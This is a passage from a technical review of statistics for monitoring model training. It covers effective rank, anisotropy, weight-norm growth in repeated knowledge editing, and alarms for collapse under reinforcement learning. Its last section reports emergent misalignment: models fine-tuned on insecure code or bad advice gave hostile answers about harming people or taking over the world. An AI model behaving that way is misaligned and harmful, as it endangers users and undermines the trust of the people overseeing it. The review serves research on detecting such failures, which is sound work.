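All the numbers come from full fine-tuning of one model with 0.6 billion parameters, using three seeds and one reference text. The evidence that rank can rise sharply with damage comes only from the repeated-data recipe. Larger models and models fine-tuned with LoRA may behave differently.

Wang did not test whether the damaged models were less honest or less willing to refuse harmful requests. The conclusion that loss is the faster monitor therefore applies only to damage that appears in loss on ordinary instruction text. Loss on such text may miss a drop in refusals, but these experiments give no reason to think the spectral statistics would detect it any better.

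Loss is also an imperfect measure of capability, particularly when training data repeat. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on worked solutions for the same number of weight updates. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400 solutions, each repeated 128 times, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics and science tests than one trained on 51,200 solutions once. Repetition improved the model's reasoning even as its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, and a test of general knowledge showed no extra forgetting.

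Wang's repeated-data runs were much more extreme. They trained a far smaller model on eight examples repeated hundreds of times, and loss worsened on mathematics as well as on Dolly, so real damage is likely. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that the benefit of repetition had a limit in the smallest model they trained this way, which has 4 billion parameters. Its average accuracy rose from 8% with one pass to 29% with eight, then fell to 12% with 128. Wang did not measure accuracy on any task, so we don't know how much capability was lost in the models whose effective rank nearly doubled.

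## Rank and anisotropy as signs of capability

Wang's experiment tested one small model under a few kinds of damage. A monitor would be more useful if its statistics tracked capability in general, so that a fall in rank always meant a weaker model. Researchers have looked for this link in pretraining, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They found correlations in all three, but some are positive and others negative. In the study with the best controls, training settings account for most of the correlation.

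### Rank and loss across 108 small models

Kulkarni and colleagues pretrained models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, to separate rank from the training choices behind it. They trained 18 variants of each size, which differed in learning rate, amount of text, batch size (the number of sequences behind each weight update) and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). The table shows each statistic's Spearman correlation with loss on familiar text. Spearman correlations compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

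| Statistic | Raw correlation with loss | After controlling for training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Effective rank, final hidden states | +0.77 | −0.12 |
| Average cosine, unembedding matrix | +0.60 | −0.17 |
| Average cosine, final hidden states | +0.39 | −0.03 |

In the raw comparison, models with a higher-rank unembedding matrix had lower loss, as the traditional view predicts. For the final hidden states, which a fine-tuning monitor would watch, higher rank went with higher loss. Most of this hidden-state correlation comes from comparing models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text, and controlling for just those two factors leaves a correlation of −0.01. None of the controlled correlations is statistically significant.

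A developer could raise a model's rank by changing one training setting and end up with a worse model, because the settings affect rank and loss differently. In small batches, common words dominate each update and push many word vectors in similar directions, which lowers the rank of the unembedding matrix. Larger batches average this effect out, so rank goes up, but loss improves only up to a certain batch size and then gets worse. Stronger weight decay also raised rank, yet the smallest models did best with weak decay. Ending training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak, instead of near zero, raised both rank and loss.

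Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether rank predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned all the models on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages, then measured loss on the original kind of text again. After controls, the correlations between that loss and either kind of rank before fine-tuning lay between −0.18 and 0.02, and none was significant. The models with the weakest weight decay had the most collapsed unembedding matrices and still tended to do best. The average cosine of the hidden states did correlate significantly with the loss, but the correlation was +0.27 after the Python training and −0.27 after the mathematics. All these statistics were measured before fine-tuning, so the results don't directly test a monitor that tracks changes during the run.

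Rank did reveal one weakness that ordinary loss missed. Developers often quantise a finished model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Some 4-million-parameter models had good loss despite an extremely low unembedding rank, but their loss rose sharply after quantisation. The link between rank and performance may also be stronger in larger models. In the 75-million-parameter group, the controlled correlation between rank and loss was −0.48 and significant, compared with 0.02 in the 4-million group. With only 18 models per group and four or five control variables, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a reason not to assume the null result holds for models a hundred times larger.

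### Late degradation in Pythia-14M

The best-known argument that low rank damages models is based on Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints saved throughout training. The smallest Pythia models get worse near the end of pretraining, and earlier researchers attributed this decline to the low rank of the models' unembedding matrices.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation by training a 14-million-parameter model in the style of OLMo, another open family, with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that Pythia runs each layer's attention and feed-forward steps in parallel, while the OLMo model runs them one after the other. Late in training, Pythia-14M's loss rose as its rank dropped sharply, but neither change occurred in the OLMo model. When they trained the OLMo model again on less text with a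 small batch size, its rank fell far lower, but its loss still did not rise.

So a low rank is not enough to cause the degradation. The speed of the fall may matter more, since rank dropped abruptly in Pythia-14M and gradually in the healthy OLMo run. This is encouraging for monitoring, because sudden changes can be detected without knowing what level is healthy. But the drop coincided with the rise in loss rather than preceded it, and the evidence comes from a single degraded model. Pythia-14M also had an unusually large weight norm, so the loss and the rank may have a common cause. Kulkarni and colleagues advise developers not to stop a training run merely because effective rank is falling.

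### Rank can fall while a model learns

Li and colleagues tracked the hidden states of OLMo-2 and Pythia models through pretraining and found that the effective rank of their covariance goes through three phases. It collapses during the first steps, as the learning rate ramps up, then expands two- to threefold, and later contracts again. Loss falls almost steadily throughout, so these phases are not visible in the loss curve.

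Capability improved during both the expansion and the later contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, rose mostly during the contraction. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, and the match was closest near the end of that phase. An alarm triggered by falling rank would therefore have gone off while TriviaQA accuracy was improving.

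Li and colleagues studied a simplified linear model that may explain why the contraction is normal. The model first learns to separate common words, which spreads its representations over more directions. When it then learns rarer words, it has too few dimensions to give each its own direction, so it reuses the dominant directions and variance concentrates there. The contraction disappeared when they made all words equally common or gave the model as many dimensions as words. Real language models have a skewed vocabulary and far fewer dimensions than words, so we should expect some contraction from ordinary next-word training.

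Li and colleagues also tested which directions the models depend on. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance in OLMo-2-7B's hidden states, accuracy on SciQ fell from 97% to 16%, worse than guessing among four options. Accuracy stayed at 97% when they deleted those ten directions instead. This is causal evidence that a skill can depend on directions with little variance, whose loss would barely change the top share.

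### Post-training stages move rank in both directions

During post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining, rank in Li and colleagues' Llama model rose with supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell with reinforcement learning. They suggest that preference training raises rank because learning to separate preferred from rejected answers resembles contrastive learning in vision, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart.

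The fall during reinforcement learning accompanied both a gain and a loss in performance on competition mathematics. Li and colleagues scored the model with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. After 2,400 steps, the model's pass@16 had risen. Its pass@256 had fallen, probably because its answers had become less varied. A user who wants one good answer would call this change an improvement, but a developer planning more reinforcement learning might prefer the earlier model for its more varied answers.

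Rising rank was not a clear sign of health either. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on two instruction datasets and had another model judge the resulting chat models against each other. One model's win rate fell from 14% to 9% as the pretraining and rank of the starting checkpoint increased. They interpret this as growing sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. But rank and pretraining length rose together, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible.

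*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite change for supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA, first on general instructions, then on mathematics, code and finally safety data that teaches refusal. After each stage, they ran the same 12,000 reference texts through the model. They also gave each checkpoint a fixed amount of training on a new task to see how well it could still learn. The table gives effective rank as a share of its maximum.

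| Checkpoint | Score on skill just trained | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Output entropy | Score on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 54.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.34 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 4.12 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 3.88 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 3.74 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 3.21 | 60.7 |
| Refresh | | 0.64 | 0.14 | 3.67 | 65.2 |

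Effective rank and the new-task score fell together at every stage up to the safety training. This alone proves little, because anisotropy, output entropy (how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words) and the number of completed stages changed along with them. The refresh, a short extra round of general instruction training, is more informative because rank and the new-task score both rose even though it added a stage. More training therefore doesn't always lower them. But general instruction data might improve the ability to learn new tasks for reasons unrelated to rank.

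Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for a link. Suppose a new task requires the model to tell examples apart along some direction $v$, and let $\sigma_v^2$ be the variance of the hidden states in that direction. In a simplified linear model, the number of examples needed to learn the task grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_v^2},$$

so halving the variance doubles the number of examples. The argument applies only to tasks whose direction has lost variance. A fall in overall rank does not identify those tasks.

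An alarm triggered by falling rank could lead an operator to undo safety training. With a threshold of 0.60, it would have sounded exactly once in this chain, just after the safety stage taught the model to refuse harmful requests. An operator who responded by returning to the previous checkpoint would have removed that training. Rank was lowest after the safety stage partly because that stage came last, and the mathematics stage lowered rank by the same 0.05. But when Liu and colleagues compared types of training data, safety data also gave the highest combined collapse score in all four models. The alarm might still have correctly indicated that the model had become harder to teach, but it would have been wrong as a sign of harmful fine-tuning. The tables give no refusal score after the refresh, so it is unclear whether the recovery in rank weakened the model's refusals.

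These numbers are limited evidence. Liu and colleagues say they used three seeds for the core runs on the smallest models, but their tables have no error bars. They describe a regression to test whether rank predicts later learning after controlling for current performance and the amount of training, but they report no coefficients. They also say the target score improves at every stage, but it dips after the code training.

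The effective rank that Liu and colleagues report, 0.74 of the maximum, is also puzzlingly high. Wang's values for Qwen3-0.6B, computed on normalised tokens, are about 0.30 of the maximum in a middle layer and 0.19 in the last. The models and texts differ, but Liu and colleagues describe no treatment of massive activations. Without it, these activations would normally push the effective rank close to zero.

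Even setting the doubtful numbers aside, supervised fine-tuning does not change rank in a consistent direction. It raised rank in Li and colleagues' measurements and lowered it in Wang's healthy runs. The studies used different models and datasets, and Li and colleagues sampled only the last token of each text, while Wang sampled all of them. Nobody has run both measurements on the same checkpoints to find out which difference matters.

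### Similar retrieval skill with different geometry

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector so that a search program can find texts with similar meanings. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on synonyms and dictionary definitions. After fine-tuning, the correct definition appeared in the top ten results for 65% of terms, up from 55%. Anisotropy, measured as average cosine, fell from 0.126 to 0.012, while effective rank stayed at 247. An operator watching only rank would have seen no change, even though the fine-tuning was clearly useful.

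The geometry depended mainly on whether an encoder was also trained on hard negatives, which are definitions that look right but are wrong, such as a correct definition with "not" inserted. The table compares two encoders that differ only in this training.

| | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct definition in top ten | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Anisotropy | 0.166 | 0.015 |
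| Effective rank | 194 | 239 |
| Telling a definition from its negation (AUROC) | 0.528 | 0.984 |

The two encoders find definitions equally well, despite an elevenfold difference in anisotropy. However, the one trained without hard negatives is barely better than chance at telling a definition from its negation, while the other is nearly perfect. A change in anisotropy detected during monitoring could likewise accompany a large change in a skill that nobody is testing, or no change in the skill that matters.

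The useful fine-tune made the encoder worse at matching paraphrased noun phrases. The share of correct answers in the top ten fell from 70% to 66%, even though anisotropy improved by the usual standard. Mohr and colleagues trained each encoder with only one seed. Sentence encoders are also trained by comparing vectors directly, so training may change their anisotropy more than it would a chat model's.

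### The Collapse Index

Some researchers have designed new statistics specifically to give early warning. The Collapse Index, which Kalinowski proposed, measures changes in the shape of a cloud of vectors instead of its spectrum. The program links each vector to its nearest neighbours and fills in triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents wherever all the corners are linked. It then counts the separate pieces $\beta_0$, the loops $\beta_1$ and the enclosed hollows $\beta_2$. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, it finds the vectors that moved furthest and updates the structure only around them. The index is

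$$CI = 0.05\,(\Delta\beta_0+\Delta\beta_1+\Delta\beta_2) + 0.30\,\chi - 0.40\,R + 0.15\,B.$$

Each $\Delta\beta$ is the fall in a count since the previous epoch. The program simplifies the calculation by pairing off parts of the structure that cancel each other. This leaves a small set of critical parts, and $\chi$ measures how much of that set has changed. $R$ is the typical number of links between a loop and the nearest edit, so a small $R$ means loops are fragile. $B$ is the share of the calculation that the program had to redo. Kalinowski converted each quantity to standard deviations within its run and chose the weights by judgement.

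The terms for $\chi$, $R$ and $B$ carry 85% of the weight, and all three respond to how much the neighbourhoods are changing, so rapid but harmless training could also raise the index. If the conversion to standard deviations uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole run, as the description suggests, the index at epoch 5 depends on what happens at epoch 25. A live monitor would need a version that uses only past values.

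Kalinowski tested the index on three small encoders while training them for 30 epochs, with three seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. The learning rate was 0.001 and never decreased. That is 50 times the base rate Mohr and colleagues used on their encoder, so the runs were much harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. On average, the index reacted about 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, a measure of how evenly variance is spread over directions. For two of the encoders, it reacted about four to five epochs before performance dropped.

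Kalinowski measured these leads by shifting the index against the performance curve by various numbers of epochs and taking the shift with the strongest correlation. Two curves that both drift steadily over 30 epochs will correlate at many shifts, so the best shift may have little to do with when an alarm would sound. For the encoder with the strongest results, a shifted correlation beat the unshifted one in only 63% of settings. For the standard BERT model, it did so in 52%, and the average correlation had the wrong sign, with a higher index preceding better performance. Kalinowski also tried the index on models of dated facts trained from scratch, where it led IsoScore in 30% of experiments and roughly tied with it in 40%. None of these tests used an alarm threshold, so they provide no false positive rate.

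### An alert for reinforcement learning

The Mirrored Entanglement Index comes closer to a working early warning. Huang, Xu and Li designed it for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, 2026). In the most common method, GRPO, the model samples a group of answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Accuracy often improves for a while and then collapses suddenly. Huang and colleagues saw this with five versions of the training and with both Qwen and Phi models.

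The index measures how similar the sampled answers are from the point of view of training. For answer $i$, let $v_i$ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's word scores, which is the change in scores that would most increase the probability of that answer. For a group of $G$ answers,

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}.$$

If the gradients are all perpendicular, the index is 1. It rises as they line up and reaches $G$ when they are identical. The calculation uses answers already sampled during training and requires no labels or hidden states.

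Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level in two Qwen models before reinforcement learning. This threshold is very sensitive. For 16 answers whose gradients have equal length and an average cosine of $c$, the index is $1 + 15c$, which reaches the threshold when $c$ is about 0.0009. In the GRPO runs, the index crossed the threshold early in training, before its final surge and before accuracy collapsed.

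Their theory explains why a warning should be possible. They call a set of answers a strategy if making one of them more likely also makes the others more likely. One theorem shows that, under their assumptions about learning rate and answer length, training concentrates nearly all the probability on a single strategy. A second gives a lower bound on the number of usable strategies, which grows with accuracy as

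$$m\,N^{P-\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the initial number of strategies per problem, $N$ the number of test problems, $P$ the accuracy and $\gamma$ a measure of how often different problems share the same answers. Training reduces the number of strategies until the model can no longer sustain its accuracy. The index rises during this concentration, which comes before the collapse.

The theory also predicts when the alarm will be misleading. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, many problems share the same answer, so $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the bound no longer requires many strategies. Huang and colleagues note that concentration need not cause a collapse there. An alarm there could therefore be false even if the index measured concentration correctly.

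The main healthy runs used for comparison come from the paper's own training method, which deliberately keeps several strategies in use. Under that method, the index stayed low and accuracy stayed stable. That shows a difference between runs, but ordinary runs that happened not to collapse would give a better estimate of the false positive rate. An operator who stopped training at the first alarm might also have lost much of the gain from GRPO, which raised Qwen3-4B's score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition from 13% to 43%.

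Output entropy, a simpler statistic, can also give an early indication of how this kind of training will go. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared Qwen checkpoints that had received different amounts of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. The "rank" in its title means the ordering of the checkpoints, not matrix rank. Checkpoints with higher entropy before GRPO tended to reach higher peak pass@10 scores during it, with a correlation of 0.69. By the tenth step of GRPO, the correlation had risen to 0.82.

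Accuracy on a single attempt before GRPO correlated at −0.75 with the later result, so a developer who chose the checkpoint with the best test score would have ended up with the worst final result. Entropy, which needs no labels, was a better guide here than a behavioural evaluation. The correlations come from only 15 observations of one model family, but entropy takes little enough compute to serve as a baseline for any geometric index in reinforcement learning.

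## Growing weight norms in repeated knowledge editing

As a model undergoes repeated knowledge editing, the norm of the edited weight matrices keeps rising, and the model eventually loses its general abilities. This pattern is more consistent than those of rank and anisotropy, which can move in either direction while a model improves.

Knowledge editing means changing a few weight matrices so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question, such as who holds an office. The most common methods treat the second matrix of a feed-forward block, $W$, as a lookup table. The block's internal activation at the last token of the subject's name is a key $k$, and the output $v = Wk$ is the value stored under it. An edit first uses gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the model give the new answer, without changing any weights. It then solves directly for a change to $W$ that maps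 the key to this value and disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible. MEMIT balances these two aims by least squares, while AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions along which existing keys have almost no component.

### Norm growth and lost abilities

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) inserted 10,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, changing one matrix in each of layers 4 to 8. The norms of those matrices grew to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and to about twice with AlphaEdit. The matrices in other layers stayed the same. By the end, the MEMIT model rated the new fact more likely than the old one in only 49.7% of tests, which is about chance, and the AlphaEdit model did so in 72.7%.

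General abilities also collapsed. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3's scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell to near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Guessing would score far higher, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

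The weight norm rises from the first edit, long before the collapse, but so does the number of edits. A useful alarm would have to show when the collapse is near. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits lasted for thousands of edits. The norm then surged at around 6,000 edits, when accuracy also fell sharply. The plotted values are 400 edits apart, so a lead of less than 400 edits would not be visible.

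A more elaborate weight statistic lagged behind the model's decline. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the dominant part of each edited matrix, built from its largest singular values, was to the original. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the model's scores fell rapidly after about 1,000, but the similarity dropped sharply only after about 1,500.

It is also unclear how much growth should trigger an alarm. Liu, Liu and colleagues built an editor that makes edits one at a time but, under certain conditions, ends with the same weights as if it had made them all at once. On Qwen3-8B, the edited matrices grew by 4% to 25% between the 1,000th and 10,000th edits, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. AlphaEdit's matrices had doubled after 10,000 edits, and the GLUE results suggest that the damage occurred well before then. Harmless and harmful amounts of growth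 may therefore be close together.

### How a larger matrix overrides other layers

Each block of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The final hidden state is therefore a sum,

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} a^i + \sum_{i=1}^{L} m^i,$$

where $h^0$ is the token's initial vector, $a^i$ the output of layer $i$'s attention block and $m^i$ the output of its feed-forward block. Enlarging the edited matrix in a layer generally makes that layer's $m^i$ longer.

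The model rescales this sum before predicting the next word, so its direction matters more than its length. Longer vectors have more influence on that direction. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length lies 45 degrees from each. If one vector is ten times longer than the other, the sum lies less than 6 degrees from the longer one.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured this shift on Wikipedia text. In the original Llama-3-8B, layer 8's feed-forward output supplied about 1% of the summed lengths of all block outputs. After 10,000 edits, it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Together, the five layers that MEMIT edited supplied 85%. This helps the edits succeed because those layers can override the rest of the model, but it leaves the layers that other tasks need with little influence. The researchers propose this as one cause of the lost abilities. They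 suspect overfitting is another, since the editing methods make the model far more confident of inserted facts than of facts it learned in pretraining.

### The feedback loop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth can accelerate. In a simplified editor that treats all key directions alike, edit $n$ changes the squared norm by

$$\|W_n\|_F^2 - \|W_{n-1}\|_F^2 = \frac{\|v_n^{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_n^{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k_n\|^2}.$$

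The norm rises whenever the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. The old value is $W_{n-1}k_n$, so it tends to lengthen as the matrix's norm grows. The search for the new value starts from the old one and adds a correction, so the new value lengthens too. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both rise roughly linearly with $\|W\|_F^2$, with a steeper slope for new values. A larger norm therefore leads to a larger increase at the next edit.

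The norm grows like compound interest. If each edit added 0.5% to the squared norm, the norm would double about every 280 edits, and its logarithm would rise linearly with the number of edits. Under MEMIT, the logarithms of the measured norms of Llama 3 and GPT-J (an older model with 6 billion parameters) closely fit a straight line.

Liu, Liu and colleagues prove slower growth under the assumption that the correction each edit requires has a fixed maximum size. The norm then grows at most linearly with the number of edits if the editor ignores earlier edits, and at most logarithmically if it protects them. The feedback loop breaks this assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that explosive growth can occur near collapse.

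Exponential growth may not last either. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-J run, the norm of one matrix rose 53-fold over the first 2,000 MEMIT edits, from 106 to 5,590, but less than fourfold over the next 8,000, to 20,947. The exponential formula probably describes growth before collapse better than growth afterward.

### Holding the norm down

Interventions on the norm provide the best evidence that norm growth causes damage. Liu, Zhu and colleagues rescaled every new value vector to the typical length of such vectors in the unedited model, without changing its direction. They counted a model as collapsed when a combined score for its edits fell to 60 out of 100 or lower.

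| Model and editor | Edits before collapse | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse in 20,877 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 17,000 | no collapse in 20,877 |

With rescaling, AlphaEdit also kept most GLUE scores stable through all 20,877 edits. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues made single edits to a fresh model, MEMIT succeeded 98.2% of the time with or without rescaling, so rescaling probably doesn't protect the model simply by weakening each edit. Even with rescaling, MEMIT eventually collapsed under repeated edits, so norm growth is unlikely to be the only cause of collapse.

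The order of edits also matters. AlphaEdit scored 55 after 1,500 edits when the edits that required the largest changes came first, compared with 82 in the usual order. With rescaling, the scores for different orders were within 3 points of each other. An operator who only counted edits would miss the risk that comes from their order.

Other ways of limiting growth have had mixed results. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added a penalty on $\|W - W_0\|_F^2$ to MEMIT. On Llama-3-8B, edit success after 10,000 edits rose from 49.7% to 85.7%, and the model kept its general abilities for much longer. The same penalty did not noticeably help EMMET, an editor that forces every new fact to fit exactly. Because the penalty restricts every change to the matrix, including changes that leave its norm the same, it tests the role of norm growth less cleanly than rescaling does. In *BetaEdit*, Liu,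 Liu and Li (2026) found that shrinking each MEMIT update slowed the growth of the total change but made the edits less successful.

The direction of a change can matter more than its size. Zhang and colleagues added random changes of identical norm to different parts of Llama 3's weight matrices. Changes to the directions with the largest singular values sharply reduced GLUE scores, while changes to those with the smallest had little effect. They built a filter that removes any part of an edit that lies along the dominant directions. In GPT-J, the matrix that had reached a norm of 20,947 without the filter ended at 163 with it, although the filter sets no limit on the norm. Explosive growth may therefore partly result from edits that disturb important directions. The filtered matrix still grew by 55%, yet 97.6% of the edits succeeded, so growth of that size does not necessarily ruin a model.

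*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at hidden-state directions with little variance. It divides an edit's effect along each direction by the typical size of the hidden states there, so a small absolute change can be a large relative one. In MEMIT runs, the median of this ratio had a rank correlation of −0.96 with edit success, but in AlphaEdit runs it was −0.20 and not significant. The ratio does not directly measure damage, because a large relative change in a direction the model barely uses may do no harm.

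### Weight norms can rise while activation norms fall

An alarm based on norm growth has to specify which norm it tracks. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) used ROME, an earlier editing method, to make 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL, all in layer 17. The norm of the edited matrix rose, but the average norm of the hidden states after that layer fell, reaching almost half its original value at layer 40. The average norm before layer 17 did not change.

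This is compatible with the edited layer gaining influence. Gupta, Fang and colleagues explain that the edited matrix's outputs become longer while later activations become shorter, so the edited layer contributes a larger share of those activations. An operator who recorded only late-layer hidden-state lengths and set an alarm for increases would have missed the damage.

The hidden states also changed direction. Gupta, Fang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unedited model that could tell apart hidden states from different layers with almost 100% accuracy. After editing, the classifiers began to mistake one layer's hidden states for another's, starting just after the edited layer. This gives an operator a second sign of trouble that does not depend on the hidden states' length, though the researchers did not test whether it appears before the model loses ability.

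### Ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning lacks two features that make repeated editing destructive. An editor's second step has no learning rate, so it makes whatever change is needed to produce the target value, whereas fine-tuning limits the size of each step in advance. With the widely used Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. A thousand steps at a rate of 0.00001 can move it by about 0.01, and usually move it much less because the steps partly cancel. Fine-tuning also usually spreads its changes over all layers, so no single layer needs to dominate the residual stream.

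Norms can still grow in ordinary training. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that the norms of Llama-2-7B's attention and feed-forward matrices rose after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python, and after both full and LoRA fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions. They consider this growth harmless, probably because all the matrices grew together, but they report no ability tests for these models. If they are right, an alarm triggered by any increase in norm would go off during healthy training.

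By contrast, the weight norm hardly changed in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the singular values of attention matrices by at most about 0.005, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values. Training mainly rotated the matrices' singular vectors, which does not affect the norm.

The updates can be tiny. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning changed the feed-forward weights of a 14-billion-parameter model by 0.11%. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, the change was 0.015% after 100 steps. If these figures compare the norm of the update with that of the original weights, the weight norm cannot have changed by a larger percentage. MEMIT's tenfold growth is thousands of times greater. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning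 moves weights further than reinforcement learning does in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning typically left at least 70% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning often left only 5% to 15% unchanged. But these percentages depend on numerical precision, because low-precision storage rounds away the smallest changes. With 32-bit weights, the fine-tunes in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) left at most 0.001% of attention and feed-forward weights unchanged.

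For ordinary fine-tuning, the norm of the update, $\|W_t - W_0\|_F$, is therefore more sensitive than the norm of the weights. It depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the healthy runs used for comparison need the same settings. LoRA update norms have also been poor detectors of emergent misalignment.

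## The onset of emergent misalignment

Weight norms in edited models climb steadily, so an operator has to decide how much growth is too much. A sudden internal change would be a better warning because it stands out from the rest of the run. Emergent misalignment became a promising place to look for one in 2025, when researchers reported that a very small adapter abruptly changed direction around the time the model became misaligned. But a later attempt to reproduce this found no internal signal that reliably predicted harmful behaviour, and in other experiments misalignment mostly increased gradually.

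### The discovery and how misalignment is scored

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, including answers about harming people or taking over the world. A model trained on secure code did not give such answers. The misalignment rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The often-cited rate of 20% comes from eight questions selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

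Later work found emergent misalignment with other data but not in every model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and also with reinforcement learning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Misalignment generally increased with model size in their experiments, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 datasets.

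*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also warns that the misalignment rate depends on the judge, the prompts and the threshold. The threshold matters especially for judging when misalignment begins. In the usual method, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and training lowers their average in equal steps from 75 to 60, 45 and 30. The share below 30 then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 16% and 50%, so the misalignment rate seems to rise suddenly even though the average falls steadily. An internal statistic that changed as steadily as the average would seem to give an early warning, but the average score would have given it just as early.

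### A rank-one adapter that changes direction

The main evidence for a sharp internal change comes from Turner and colleagues, who set out in 2025 to reproduce emergent misalignment in the simplest possible setting. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank one on a single weight matrix. With $r = 1$, the matrices $B$ and $A$ reduce to a column vector $b$ and a row vector $a^{\top}$, and the layer computes

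$$W_0x + b\,(a^{\top}x),$$

up to a scaling constant. The input $x$ affects only how much of $b$ the adapter adds, so all of the adapter's direct influence on the layer's output lies along one line. If $b$ turns during training, the adapter has started to push the model in a different direction.

Turner and colleagues measured this turning by comparing the adapter's position at one step with its positions shortly before and after. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, who repeated the measurement, used a gap of five steps:

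$$c_t = \frac{(b_{t-5}-b_t)\cdot(b_{t+5}-b_t)}{\|b_{t-5}-b_t\|\,\|b_{t+5}-b_t\|}.$$

If $b$ moves in a straight line, the earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of $b_t$ and $c_t$ is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. Because the formula uses the position five steps ahead, a live monitor would report a turn at least five steps late. The formula also becomes unreliable when the adapter hardly moves, because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and give values near 0. To limit this, Rao and colleagues left out points where the adapter had moved very little.

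Turner and colleagues found a rotation of the adapter and a clear peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the trained weights. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a speculative theory paper that reviews this work, says the adapter learns its misaligned direction within a narrow window of steps, and that the transition is visible in both the weights and the model's behaviour. On that account, the internal and behavioural changes happened at roughly the same time. This would help researchers find the steps at which misalignment develops, but it doesn't show that an operator would have had time to act.

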